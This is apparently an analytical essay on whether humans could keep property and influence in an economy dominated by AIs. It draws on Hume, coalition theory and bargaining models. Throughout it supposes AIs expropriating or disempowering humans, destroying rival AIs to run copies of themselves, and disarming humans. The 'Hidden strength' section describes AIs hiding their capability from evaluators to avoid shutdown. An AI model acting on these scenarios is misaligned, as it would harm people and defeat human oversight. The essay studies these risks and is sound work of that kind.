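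Retirees today have protections that humans among AIs might lack. They vote, most have younger relatives who care about them, and the workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves. AIs can likewise expect to become obsolete, but the other two protections are harder to reproduce. A commenter on Patel's essay points out that groups that lose their economic power, such as the European aristocracy, rarely keep their political power. This is a bigger problem for Patel's version than for Hanson's, because Patel wants a government that can tax AIs and pay humans an income, while Hanson's retirees live on what they already own.

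### Losing property lawfully

AIs could obey every law and still leave humans with nothing. *On owning galaxies*, a sceptical response to Patel and others, argues that an advanced AI could surely find a legally binding way to get people to sign their property away. Courts today cancel some contracts that one side obtained by deception or pressure. Courts run by AIs could do the same for humans, but they would need a reason to.

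Humans could also lose their property through taxes. Suppose that 8 billion humans share a political system with 8 trillion AIs and everyone has one vote. Humans would have about 0.1 per cent of the votes. The AIs could tax land so heavily that owners who did not use it very productively, including most humans, would have to sell.

A tax like that would be harder to resist than a robbery, because it would apply to every owner at the same rate and no AI would have to worry that a majority had got away with plundering a minority. Humans' best hope would be that retired AIs also lived on land and savings and voted against the tax. Hanson accepts that richer neighbours might outbid humans for scarce things such as homes with a sea view, but expects modest savings to support many descendants as long as property stays secure.

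### Hens, mice and David Hume

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the whole comparison with retirees. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer might rob people too. In the same way, one AI could watch another take human property and still trust it with AI property. If the AIs can inspect each other's minds, they would not need to guess whether that trust is justified.

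Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city of humans and mice whose laws give the mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice vote by running across a board with the options written on it, and the humans must obey. Nobody could say when this arrangement would end or what would replace it, but Yudkowsky and Soares confidently expect the humans to end up with nearly all the power. They think a world in which superintelligences treat humans as the owners of almost everything on Earth would be just as unstable.

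The mouse city is a good argument against expecting humans to both rule and own most things. It is a weaker argument against Hanson's scenario, in which humans are retirees who own a small share and give no orders. The people in the city would gain a great deal by ignoring the mice, whereas AIs would gain little by robbing the retirees. The hen is a more serious challenge to Hanson's scenario, because the farmer takes her egg even though it is worth very little. Taking it doesn't hurt the farmer's reputation, since everyone already agrees that hens own nothing.

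Assadi answers that hens never took part in the system of property. Ants cannot understand an offer, so people do not trade with them. Grace has argued that if ants could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Humans can understand an offer from an AI, and they already own things under the law that AIs would inherit. If the farmer took eggs from an elderly neighbour's kitchen, onlookers would call it theft.

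One of Barnett's critics doubted that AIs would keep seeing humans this way. The critic argued that if many AIs slowly took over the economy and cared about humans roughly as much as humans care about flies, humans would have almost no leverage and almost nothing to trade. The raw materials in human cities would be worth far more than human labour. The critic also thought that weaker human groups had fared badly in similar situations, even when the stronger side was divided.

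The philosopher David Hume described much the same situation in 1751 in *Of Justice*, a section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. Hume argued that rules of property exist only because they are useful to the people who keep them. He imagined rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make humans feel the effects of their resentment. People would be bound out of humanity to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain people, and the creatures could have no property of their own. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," Hume wrote.

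If AIs take the place of the humans in Hume's example, it supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But Hume's reason is that "no inconvenience ever results from the exercise of a power" so great, and Hanson and Grace dispute this. Although the creatures cannot inconvenience their masters, taking from the creatures might make the masters less safe from each other, and a rule against it would then be useful in Hume's own sense. Hume did not consider that possibility, because the masters in his example act as one.

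Hume does describe a case where personal ties between two groups weaken the division between them. He thought that men acting together were strong enough to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" through their influence on individual men. Hume was too optimistic about the law, since a husband in England continued to control most of his wife's property until reforms in the late nineteenth century. So a group can have few rights for a very long time even when its ties to the more powerful group are as close as marriage.

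Hume also thought that the boundaries of justice widen as separate societies find it useful to deal with each other. Patel similarly argues that because humans will start with nearly all the computers and capital, the first very capable AIs will do better by dealing with humans than by going off on their own. That could bring AIs into the human property system early. But in Hume's account the rules lose their force wherever they stop being useful, so nothing in it would keep humans inside the boundary once AIs no longer benefited from dealing with them.

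### Whether AIs would fear being next

The precedent argument fails if AIs are not afraid for their own property. Filan suggests that AIs could adopt a rule that lets those who do useful work take the property of those who do none. Humans could then lose their property while working AIs felt safe. Assadi replies that these AIs would not feel safe for long, because an AI that works today will one day be obsolete but still own its savings, which the same rule would let others take.

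This is a good argument against a rule that protects only the property of those who are useful, but it doesn't apply to a rule that excludes humans for being human, because no AI will ever become human. Obsolete AIs could support a rule that protected every AI, working or retired, and left humans out. Barnett's comparison with pensioners works only if AIs put humans and obsolete AIs in the same category.

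AIs may also have less reason than people to fear becoming obsolete. An AI whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips loses nothing when a better system with the same goal takes over its assets. An AI that can keep upgrading itself may never become obsolete. Assadi asks why humans could not keep upgrading themselves too. Filan thinks AIs would be easier to upgrade because their designers can plan for it from the start, whereas human brains did not evolve to be upgraded.

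Even the most advanced AIs, which have no stronger AIs to fear, might leave human property alone to avoid alarming the weaker AIs that work for them. Filan and Assadi discuss a world in which the best AIs do 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 per cent and humans do none. If the best AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might expect to be robbed next and go on strike or demand higher wages.

Filan points out that the best AIs could instead destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. That would make conquest more tempting than it is among humans, who cannot copy themselves onto conquered land. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers first. Small, simple AIs may also be the cheapest choice for repetitive work, in which case the victors would just end up rebuilding them. How well the threat works depends on how hard computers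 are to break, which neither claims to know.

Verified agreements could remove AIs' fear that robbing humans would set a precedent for robbing AIs. If AIs could prove to each other that they would stop after robbing humans, the first robbery would set no such precedent. The law argument depends most here on whether AIs can read each other's minds. But an AI cannot inspect a successor that nobody has built yet, so a pact among existing AIs would not fully protect them from later ones.

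Human behaviour offers some evidence about how strong this kind of fear is. People kill pigs for food, even though more powerful AIs may soon be able to treat people the same way. Assadi says that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will certainly know that they will have successors. However, people who work on AI risk have thought about it, and Filan's impression is that most of them are not vegetarians. Assadi also argues that pigs are a poor match for humans who respect AI property, because pigs do not take part in any system of mutual restraint and sparing them would not uphold one.

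### How sharp the line would be

Ownership could be the first area where the division between humans and AIs becomes unclear. A company might have AI managers, human and AI shareholders, and loans from a fund that invests for both. An AI that seized the humans' share would have to separate it from the rest, which would hurt AI shareholders and lenders. If humans kept most of their wealth in land and houses, an AI could take it without affecting any other AI's property.

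Assadi considers gradual development the safer case. AIs that slowly join human organisations would come to depend on existing property law, while a separate society of very powerful AIs that suddenly met human society would have little stake in it. Assadi therefore wants the law to let AIs earn wages and own things. Treating them only as property would give every AI, and no human, the same grievance.

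Assadi expects large differences in ability to matter less once everyone is in the same system. Amazon has lawyers and software that a man selling ice cream on a beach could not understand, yet it does not take his stock. But police and courts more powerful than Amazon protect the ice-cream seller. Humans among AIs would need enforcers of that kind, which would themselves be AIs.

Humans and AIs would still differ in some ways, however well they mixed. AIs can copy themselves, and they may find it easy to tell who is human. Shared ownership gives AIs more to lose by singling out humans, but it does not make humans harder to identify. Shared ownership would protect humans best if AIs also differed greatly from one another, because being human would then be only one of many differences that might matter in a conflict.

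Assadi puts the risk of a disaster such as extinction or human slavery at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Much of the remaining risk is that a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and so no longer needs anyone else's trust. These are one advocate's guesses, and they depend heavily on development being gradual.

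Filan raises a further danger, that some AI might rob humans even if almost every AI has good reason to keep the system. If each of 200 AIs independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, through bad judgement or unusual goals, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. Assadi hopes the others would punish the thief to protect the system. If they let the theft go unpunished, it would set the precedent they were supposed to fear, and so give them a reason to stop keeping the law.

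If AIs come to own property, their treatment of obsolete AIs will be an early sign of what humans can expect. Newer AIs that regularly took the savings of older ones would be unlikely to leave human property alone. If they didn't take those savings, humans would still need to find out whether that protection covered all owners or only AIs.

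## Coalition models: when the weakest party survives

Even if the AIs' law covered only AIs, humans might be safe as long as some AIs needed them as allies. Two mathematical models, one of states and one of dictatorships, show when a weak party is useful enough to survive. Neither is about AI, so the examples here applying them to humans and AIs are illustrations rather than forecasts.

### Parties that others need

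In 1986 the political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook published a theory of the balance of power between states. In their model, states both want and fight with a single resource, so a state that conquers another becomes stronger. No world government protects the states.

A coalition wins if it has more than half of the total strength. A party is essential if at least one winning coalition would stop winning without it. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) call a system stable when no state risks losing its sovereignty. The central theorem is that a system is stable if and only if every party is essential.

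Suppose two AIs, A and B, have strengths of 50 and 45, and humans have 10. The total is 105, so a coalition needs more than 52.5 to win. No party has that much alone, but any two do, even B and the humans, who have 55 together. All three are essential, so in this model the humans survive although A is five times as strong as they are.

B has the clearest reason to want the humans around. If they vanished, A could conquer B, with 50 to B's 45. If A and B conquered the humans and split their 10, A would have to get exactly 2.5 and B 7.5, because any other split would leave one of them with more than half of the total and able to conquer the other.

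Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, found a similar source of safety in a different model, with two to five states. A state that joins an attack cannot stop its ally from taking advantage of it while they divide the victim, which helps the victim stay independent. Wagner suggests that the US-Soviet conflict over the division of Germany may be an example.

The humans could also protect themselves by handing 2.5 to A, which would give A exactly half of the total. B would then refuse to help A take anything more, because any further gain would give A a majority. A would refuse to help B take what the humans had left, because A would get nothing. Wagner credits Niou and another political scientist, Robert Powell, with pointing out that a threatened state would prefer to make a transfer like this before the attack, since it would lose less. The transfer only works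 if B has no chance to make a counter-offer first.

After the payment, the humans have lost a quarter of their wealth. This kind of stability protects their independence but not their wealth. Ordeshook and colleagues use a separate term, resource stability, for a system in which shares of wealth and power change only because some economies do better than others.

### A third AI

If a third AI, C, joins with a strength of 40, the total rises to 145, and a coalition needs more than 72.5 to win. Any two AIs have at least 85, so they win without the humans. One AI and the humans have at most 60, so they lose. The humans are therefore no longer essential to any winning coalition.

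If B and C threaten A, A can save itself only by getting one of them to change sides. Human help would make no difference. The intuition behind the theorem is that no party's survival depends on an inessential party, so nobody has a reason to defend it. The AIs also have little to fear from each other when they divide what the humans own. Even if A took all 10, it would have 60, and B and C together would still have 85. Russia, Prussia and Austria partitioned Poland in the eighteenth century and remained rivals afterwards.

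Giving A resources would not help the humans either. They would have to hand over 22.5 to bring A up to half of the total, and they have only 10.

Under these definitions, humans are essential when the AIs could split into two camps whose strengths differ by no more than the humans' strength. With A at 50 and B at 45, the difference is 5, so humans with 10 are essential. With three AIs at 50, 45 and 40, the most even split is 50 against 85, so humans would need at least 35. With humans at 35, B and C together would have exactly half of the total, which is just short of a win, so they would need human help.

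The number of AIs therefore matters in a surprising way. In the next table, every AI has a strength of 10 and humans have a strength of 1.

| Number of AIs | Most even split | Are humans essential? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 against 10 | Yes |
| 3 | 20 against 10 | No |
| 4 | 20 against 20 | Yes |
| 5 | 30 against 20 | No |

With four AIs, the humans are too poor to buy off an attacker, but they can offer their help instead. If three of the AIs threatened them, the humans could ask two of the three to join them in attacking the other two AIs. That coalition would have 21 of the 41 units of strength, and its victims would own 20 units, a much bigger prize than the 1 unit the humans own.

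So adding an AI can help humans or hurt them. The protection is also fragile. If one of the four AIs grows from 10 to 13, the most even split is 23 against 20, and humans with 1 are no longer essential. Unequal strengths can also make humans essential. Five AIs with 10 each cannot split evenly, but five with strengths of 13, 12, 9, 9 and 7, which add up to the same total, can split 25 against 25, and humans with 1 would decide the fight.

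In the farmland example, with AIs at 40, 30 and 30, the most even split is 40 against 60, so neither side needs the humans, who have 1, until A has seized B's data centre. Humans would become useful as allies only when the balance was close to collapse.

### How much the theorem promises

A large number of AIs might seem to make humans safe. Twenty AIs can split into two opposing camps in more than 500,000 ways. If their strengths vary, at least one split will usually be so close to equal that even a tiny human force would count as essential.

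Being essential can give humans little protection, because a single coalition that needs them is enough to make them essential, however unlikely it is to form. The only near-even split might require AIs that have been in conflict for years to take the same side, and the parties may not know each other's strengths accurately enough to find it. An AI that wanted human property would have little reason to worry if only one of half a million possible alliances needed humans.

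Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, rebuilt balance-of-power theory as a game in which no outside authority enforces agreements. They concluded only that a balance of power protects every state's sovereignty in at least one possible world, which they compared to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

Growth can end the protection even if nobody attacks anyone, the humans lose no strength and the two AIs grow at the same rate. Suppose A again starts at 50, B at 45 and the humans at 10. If both AIs double in strength while the humans stay the same, A has 100 and B has 90. A then has exactly half of the total, and all three parties are still essential. After another doubling, A has 200 and B has 180, so A is stronger than B and the humans combined and can conquer both.

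B can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack A early, while 10 units of human strength are still enough to change who wins. Ordeshook and colleagues added both growth and preventive war to the theory. The period when an AI most needs humans could therefore also be when it wants them to join a war.

### Defending every victim

In a balance of power, each party defends the others only as far as its own survival requires. Under collective security, all parties combine against any attacker, whoever the victim is. Hanson's law among robots is a form of collective security.

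In *Realism Versus Neoliberalism*, Niou and Ordeshook compare a balance of power and collective security as equilibria, situations in which no party gains by changing its behaviour alone. They find that a balance of power does not guarantee every country's security, so countries have to watch their relative shares of resources. Under collective security, every country's security is guaranteed, so countries can pursue wealth without worrying about who gains more.

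But collective security is less robust. It is not a "strong" equilibrium, which means a group of countries might gain by abandoning it together. It is also not necessarily a "perfect" one, which means countries might not want to carry out a punishment once it was called for.

Both weaknesses would matter to humans among three AIs at 50, 45 and 40. If all three AIs dropped the rule together, they could divide what the humans own, and no one else could punish them. If only A broke the rule, B and C would have to fight a damaging war on behalf of humans who could do nothing for them in return. They might do it to preserve the rule, as Grace and Hanson expect, but they could also let this one case pass.

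Niou and Ordeshook think the institutions through which countries trade and cooperate are critical to keeping collective security stable. This supports Hanson's advice that humans and robots should live and trade together, provided that the rule covers humans.

### Who ends up ruling

In 2008 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a model of how coalitions form in dictatorships, where no court can enforce a promise to share power. Each member of the ruling group has a fixed strength. A coalition with more than half of the total strength can expel everyone else. The same thing can then happen within that coalition, and so on until no one else is expelled.

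The remaining members divide the spoils in proportion to their strength, so each wants to be in the final coalition and wants its total strength to be as small as possible. But members also look ahead, and none wants to help expel a rival and then be expelled next.

This is why the model depends on self-enforcing coalitions. A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup is both strong enough to expel the rest and itself self-enforcing. A single member is always self-enforcing, so two members of unequal strength never are, because the stronger can expel the weaker. Members with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 form a self-enforcing coalition. Any two of them could expel the third, but the stronger of the two could then expel the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part.

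The rule is that the weakest self-enforcing coalition that can win ends up ruling. If no smaller coalition qualifies, everyone stays.

Acemoglu and coauthors show that this can be bad for the strong. Suppose a member with power 10 joins members with power 3, 4 and 5. The original three hold 12 of the total 22, so they can win without the newcomer. Every other winning coalition short of the full group includes the newcomer, who is stronger than all its partners combined. The three weaker members would not be safe in such a coalition, so they stay together and expel the strongest.

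It can also be bad for the weak. In a group with strengths of 2, 4, 7 and 10, a coalition needs more than 11.5 to win. The three weakest have 13 between them and could expel the member with 10, but the member with 7 would then be stronger than the other two combined and could take over. Among the members with 4, 7 and 10, none is stronger than the other two combined, so they form a self-enforcing coalition and expel the member with 2.

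Suppose the member with 2 stands for humans and the others are AIs. The humans lose their place because they are too weak to help the AI with 4 restrain the AI with 7. If human strength rises to 3.5, the two have 7.5 together, which is enough. The humans and the AIs with 4 and 7 then form the weakest self-enforcing coalition that can win, with 14.5 of the total strength of 24.5, and expel the AI with 10. The humans, who began with about 14 per cent of the total strength, end up with about 24 per cent of the spoils.

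The weakest party can therefore do very well, and the strongest may want to give up some power. In a 2009 follow-up, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin found that members of a junta may try to reduce their own power to stay in the ruling coalition. In the last example, the AI with 10 could cut its power to 6.5. It would then rule with the humans and the AI with 4, excluding the AI with 7, but it would have to convince the others that it had really given up the power.

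All this requires members who think ahead. When members care little about the future, Acemoglu and colleagues find support for economist Gordon Tullock's older argument that juntas would collapse into one-person rule. A short-sighted AI would join a stronger partner for the immediate gain and then become its next victim, until only one AI remained, as a singleton.

A ruling group of AIs might also shrink. When all members are almost equally strong, the only self-enforcing groups of up to twenty are those with 1, 3, 7 or 15 members. In a group of any other size in that range, a smaller self-enforcing group has a majority and can expel the rest. If Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences were nearly equal and could not make binding agreements, they would expel five members and stop at fifteen.

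### Opposite answers about the same world

The theory of states and the theory of dictatorships can disagree about the same set of strengths.

| Humans | AIs | Niou and Ordeshook's model | Acemoglu and coauthors' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40, 45, 50 | Humans are not essential, so the AIs can eliminate them | Humans rule with the AIs at 40 and 45, which expel the AI at 50 |
| 2 | 4, 7, 10 | Everyone is essential and survives | The three AIs rule and expel the humans |
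| 3.5 | 4, 7, 10 | Everyone is essential and survives | Humans rule with the AIs at 4 and 7, which expel the AI at 10 |

In the first row, the AIs with 40 and 45 can beat the AI with 50 without any help. But once the AI with 50 is gone, the AI with 45 could expel the AI with 40 if there were no humans in the coalition. The humans and the AI with 40 together have 50, which is more than 45, so the AI with 40 insists on keeping them. Niou and Ordeshook's test of whether a party is essential only counts the strength needed to win, so it misses that the coalition would not hold together afterwards without the humans.

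The outcome in the second row depends on whether parties can transfer strength. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, the humans could give 1.5 of their 2 units to the AI with 10. That AI would then have exactly half of the total, and no coalition could profitably attack the humans, who would keep 0.5 units. In the theory of dictatorships, nobody can give strength away, so the humans cannot protect themselves this way.

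People could probably transfer only some of their strength. They could give an AI a data centre or a power station, which might delay an attack, but not their numbers, their local knowledge or their skill at running institutions. The AI might also take the data centre and join the attack anyway, unless the transfer had made it exactly strong enough that its rivals would refuse to let it gain more. Relying on getting that amount right would be risky when nobody knows each party's strength precisely.

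Despite these differences, a party much weaker than every other party can survive in both models. But in either model, it has no protection if no coalition needs it, whether to win the fight or to keep the winners from turning on each other. This supports the third step of the objection, which concerns humans whom no AI needs. The models also show that humans could remain useful for longer than their share of the world's strength would suggest.

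It is less clear what would happen to the losers. When one state conquers another, most of the people usually live on under new rulers. A junta may shoot the members it expels or let them retire. Both models are about who keeps power, so they apply more directly to disempowerment than to extinction. Whether the losers survived would depend on what the winners wanted from them.

### If AIs can bind themselves

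In the first row of the table, humans survive because the AI with 40 cannot trust the AI with 45. If the two could bind themselves never to turn on each other, perhaps by reading each other's code or designing a joint successor, they would no longer need humans to keep the peace between them. They could then expel the humans along with the strongest AI, and the share of the AI with 45 would rise from 47 to 53 per cent.

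Binding promises could also save humans, if humans could be party to them. Suppose the humans have a strength of 2 and three AIs have strengths of 4, 7 and 10. The weakest winning coalition is the humans and the AI with 10, which together have 12 of the 23 units. If that AI could bind itself never to expel the humans, it would prefer them to any other partner, because it could keep five-sixths of the spoils. If the AIs could make binding promises only to each other, its best partner would be the AI with 4, and the humans and the AI with 7 would be left out.

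Humans gain in the first case if nobody can make binding promises, and in the second if everybody can. They lose in both if only AIs can, so it matters a great deal whether Yudkowsky is right that humans could not join the AIs' agreements.

Research on states and dictatorships supports part of this. Acemoglu and colleagues find that ruling coalitions are always larger in nondemocracies, where institutions are weak, than in democracies. Democracies produce the smallest coalition that can win, as the political scientist William Riker predicted in 1962. When partners can rely on each other, they have less need for extra members whose only role is to stop the others from breaking their agreements.

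Wagner likewise concludes that a system of states may be less stable when the states are better able to make binding agreements, contrary to much of the writing on international cooperation.

### Strengths that do not add up

Both models treat strength as a number that allies can add together. Niou and Ordeshook (1987), in *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems*, relaxed this assumption by letting a country's position make it stronger in attack or in defence. They also examined the "balancer", a country that keeps the others in check by shifting its support between them, with Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries as their example. They found that only particular countries can play this role in a stable system.

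Well-placed humans could be more valuable as allies than their numbers alone would make them. For example, if they controlled the power supply of A's data centres, they might be able to decide a war between A and B even though they could not win a battle against either. But humans could also be a net burden, because an AI allied with them would have to protect their food, clean water and breathable air from its enemies. A rival might find it easier to threaten the humans than to attack the AI itself.

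### Hidden strength

The models also assume that everyone knows how strong everyone else is. If an AI can hide some of its strength, a coalition that looks safe for humans may not be. Suppose, as before, that the humans have 3.5 and join the AIs with 4 and 7 to expel the AI with 10. But the AI that appears to have 7 really has 8. Once the strongest AI is gone, it can expel both of its partners, who have only 7.5 together.

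Mohseni models how an AI might hide its capability from human evaluators. In one case, humans would shut down any AI they knew to be highly capable, so every highly capable AI gains by appearing less so. Aligned and misaligned AIs then hide equally often, so humans can't use a low score to tell which of the capable AIs are misaligned. Humans choosing allies would face the same difficulty, because an AI's behaviour before the fight might not reveal how strong it was or what it intended to do after the victory.

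Uncertainty could protect humans too, if it made AIs cautious. An AI that did not know its rivals' strength might want to keep any ally, even one that added only 1 unit to its side. It might also avoid starting a war over human property because it could not predict who would join.

### Resources worth taking

In the theory of states, a conqueror gains the victim's resources. This is nearly true of land, computer chips and power stations, but not of skilled work, because people who have lost their freedom may refuse to work or do the job badly. If much of what humans had to offer was their willing cooperation, an AI would gain less by conquering them. Humans' advantage would shrink as AIs took over more kinds of work and property became most of what humans had left.

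War also uses up resources, and Ordeshook and colleagues include these losses in their later theory. Three AIs with 10 each might not attack humans who have 1 if seizing that 1 would use up more than it was worth. But an attacker's losses depend partly on how well the victim can resist, and may be small when the victim is very weak. Both models also leave out any concern an AI might have for humans.

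### Outside the ruling coalition

The model of dictatorships fits humans best while they still belong to the ruling coalition. Humans currently own the computers, write the laws and command the armies, so it makes sense to model them as members at the start. But most people under a dictatorship never belong to the ruling coalition, and humans could end up in their position.

*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research on non-democratic regimes. It cites researchers who argue that many of these regimes are usually balanced between factions that cannot defeat each other, rather than ruled by one person without limits. It also covers how rulers censor, disenfranchise and repress people outside the ruling group. A balance among the powerful can therefore coexist with severe treatment of everyone else, which is what the objection predicts for humans among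 AIs.

Of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002, 205 lost power in a coup, according to an estimate that Egorov and Sonin quote. These figures suggest that a ruler's inner circle is a greater threat than the general population, but they understate the influence of ordinary people, because rulers may make concessions to prevent a revolt. A ruler who cannot repress the opposition has to share resources with it or change policy.

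People under a dictatorship also do the work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so even a united ruling group needs many of them. AIs might take over all of these roles, and humans would then need another way to make sure the AIs lose something by ignoring them.

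## Bargaining and economic models: what humans can claim when AIs need them less

Humans have leverage over an AI if it loses something by ignoring them. They might withhold work that the AI relies on, or damage things it wants to keep. Mohseni uses a bargaining model to ask how much leverage humans need to stay as well off as they were before AI, and what happens when that leverage runs out.

The model divides one stock of resources between humans and AI. Most of its results treat all the AIs as a single party, so they fit best if the AIs act together or if humans deal with only one AI. Only a few extensions include rivalry among AIs.

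### A peaceful deal that leaves humans worse off

Suppose a town's farmland earns it 100 a year, and an AI then sets up nearby. If the two sides can't agree on how to share the area, the AI will outbid the town for water and electricity, and the farmland will earn only 50. The AI offers a deal under which the town earns 60, and the town accepts. Nobody has fought or broken a law, and both sides prefer this deal to no deal, but the town is poorer than before the AI arrived.

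The 50 is the town's disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. Bargaining theory guarantees each side only its disagreement point, and Mohseni points out that a stronger party can push this below what the weaker one had before. A voluntary deal can therefore leave the weaker party worse off than if the two had never met, unless each side can walk away with what it already had.

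Mohseni's test is therefore whether a deal leaves humans better off than they were before AI. This is a stricter test than survival, because a deal could fail it by leaving humans only slightly poorer than they are today.

### When trade is enough

Four quantities matter most in the model.

- **Independence**, written θ (theta), is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without humans. At 0 it can produce nothing without them, and at 1 it does not need them at all.
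- **The share humans need** is the fraction of all resources that would make humans as well off as they were before AI.
- **The upkeep share** is the fraction that humans must have to keep up the labour, institutions and infrastructure that the AI uses.
- **The cost humans can impose** is the output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce.

Before AI, humans had all the resources. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, humans can live as well as before on a tenth of them.

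Suppose an AI gives humans no weight and has nothing to fear from a conflict with them. If its independence is 0.7, human cooperation accounts for 30 per cent of its output, so it would give up at most 30 per cent of the resources to keep that cooperation. Humans need only 10 per cent, so a deal can benefit both sides. If its independence is 0.95, human cooperation accounts for only 5 per cent, and the AI would do better alone than by giving humans the 10 per cent they need. The dividing line is an independence of 0.9, as long as the upkeep share is no more than 0.1. If the upkeep share were 0.2, the AI would have to give humans more to get any benefit from them, and the line would fall to 0.8.

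The AI's capability does not affect this line. An AI that became a hundred times as productive would gain a hundred times as much from human help, but it would also produce a hundred times as much without that help. Capability matters only if it makes the AI more independent. Mohseni assumes it will, for example because robots take over the supply chain for computers. But if new tasks for humans keep appearing, the AI may continue to depend on them.

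Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. Suppose the AI can produce nothing without humans but has nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it can wait much longer for an agreement. It then has to give humans only enough to keep them working or to make them prefer the deal to a conflict, whichever is more. With an upkeep share of 0.05, and a conflict in which humans would lose half of what they had before AI, humans end up with about 62 per cent of their pre-AI welfare, even though the AI depends on them completely.

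Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of the model's settings. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 per cent of them, but the parties reached one in only 37 per cent. The AI's bargaining power explains the difference. These percentages depend on the range of settings Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

Humans who are no longer useful to an AI can still bargain by threatening to damage it. The AI would accept a deal that left them 10 per cent of the resources if a conflict would reduce its output by more than 10 per cent. But a fixed amount of damage matters less as an AI grows. If humans can destroy 5 units of output, they threaten half the output of an AI that can produce 10 units, but only 0.5 per cent for one that can produce 1,000. An AI held back only by threats would also be better off if humans disappeared, so it would have a reason to look for a safe way to disarm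 them.

### Rival AIs and rival humans

If several AIs compete, each might offer humans better terms to stop them from working with a rival. In Mohseni's version of this contest, humans can work with only one AI, and the losers manage on their own. The AIs raise their offers until the winner does no better than the losers. Humans then receive the full value of what they add, so competition removes the danger that one AI with great bargaining power keeps nearly all the gains.

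But the AIs never offer more than human help is worth to them. The next table shows how this limit affects humans who need a share of 0.1.

| Independence of the AIs | Largest share a rival AI would offer | Are humans better off than before AI? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | They break even |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | No |
| 1 | 0 | No |

More AIs would not raise these limits, because an AI has no reason to bid for help it does not need. Rivalry among AIs therefore helps humans most while they are still useful, and stops helping once they have nothing to sell. Copies of one model, or AIs run by the same developer, may also bargain as one party instead of competing.

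An AI that no longer needed human labour might still bid for human allies in a war, as in the coalition models. Under this model, it would not yet be fully independent, and it would offer humans no more than their help in the war was worth.

Competition among humans has the opposite effect. If an AI can buy the same input from several similar groups, they undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement point, however badly the AI needs the input. So humanity as a whole could be indispensable even if no single group had any leverage. A group that nobody can undercut, such as the owners of the only factories for advanced chips or a union of all the suppliers, can hold out for more.

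In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches 0.92, even if the AI gives humans no weight. Everyone else already depends on the AI's goodwill at an independence of 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes other people have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict, which seems plausible for people an AI can easily replace. The people who controlled chips and data centres would therefore have leverage, and everyone else would depend on how they used it.

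### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI is fully independent and humans cannot threaten it, trade gives it no reason to leave them anything. It will leave them something only if its goals give weight to human welfare. In the model, this weight runs from 0, for an AI that values only its own output, to 1, for one that values only human welfare.

Suppose again that humans need a share of 0.1. An AI with a capability of 10 would produce 10 units of output if it used all the resources, so leaving humans their share means giving up 1 unit. An AI with a capability of 1,000 would give up 100 units. Humans gain the same welfare in both cases, 0.63 on the model's scale. To leave humans that share, the weaker AI therefore has to value a unit of human welfare at least 1.6 times as much as a unit of its own output, and the stronger AI at least 158 times as much. The next table converts these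 ratios into weights.

| Capability of the AI | Output it gives up | Minimum weight, however the parties bargain | Weight needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

The exact weights depend on the units for welfare and output, so a weight of 0.99 does not mean that developers must get 99 per cent of an AI's goals right. The important result is that the required weight approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable. This depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as the AI becomes more capable, extra resources become worth more and more to it than to humans. An AI that wanted a fixed number of paperclips, and already had them, would give up nothing by leaving humans their share. When Mohseni reran the combinations with a goal whose value did not grow with capability, none required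 a weight of 0.9 or more.

Growth could also reduce the share of resources that humans need. If AI made resources 1,000 times as productive when humans used them, humans would need a share of only 0.001. An AI with a capability of 1,000 would then give up just 1 unit, and the minimum weight would be 0.61 again. However, an AI that gave humans no weight would still gain by taking that share.

AIs might also lose something by robbing humans, since Grace and Hanson argue that this could make AIs distrust each other. In this model, such distrust counts as a cost of conflict. Mohseni accepts that institutions could protect humans this way, but only while the cost stays large relative to what the AIs can produce. Damage from human weapons may well become trivial relative to that output, but damage from distrust might not, because richer AIs also have more to lose to each other. The model therefore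 does not refute Hanson's argument, which still depends on whether that distrust would arise at all.

Mohseni also concedes that an AI might get everything it wanted without taking anything humans have. Humans would then lose nothing when it stopped needing them, but this is unlikely if the AI has an unlimited use for land and energy. People may also want the power to correct an AI's decisions. Even when meeting their material needs takes almost none of its resources, an AI accepts correction only if it gives enough weight to human interests. The more likely humans are to use that power, the more weight the AI has to give those interests.

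### Losing influence without any defection

Humans could lose their leverage even if no AI ever broke a rule or tried to gain power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because none of these systems could function without human work and cooperation.

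Most people can buy things like coffee because they earn money by doing useful work. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of it. If AIs did the work, much less money would reach ordinary consumers, and companies would have less reason to produce what those consumers want.

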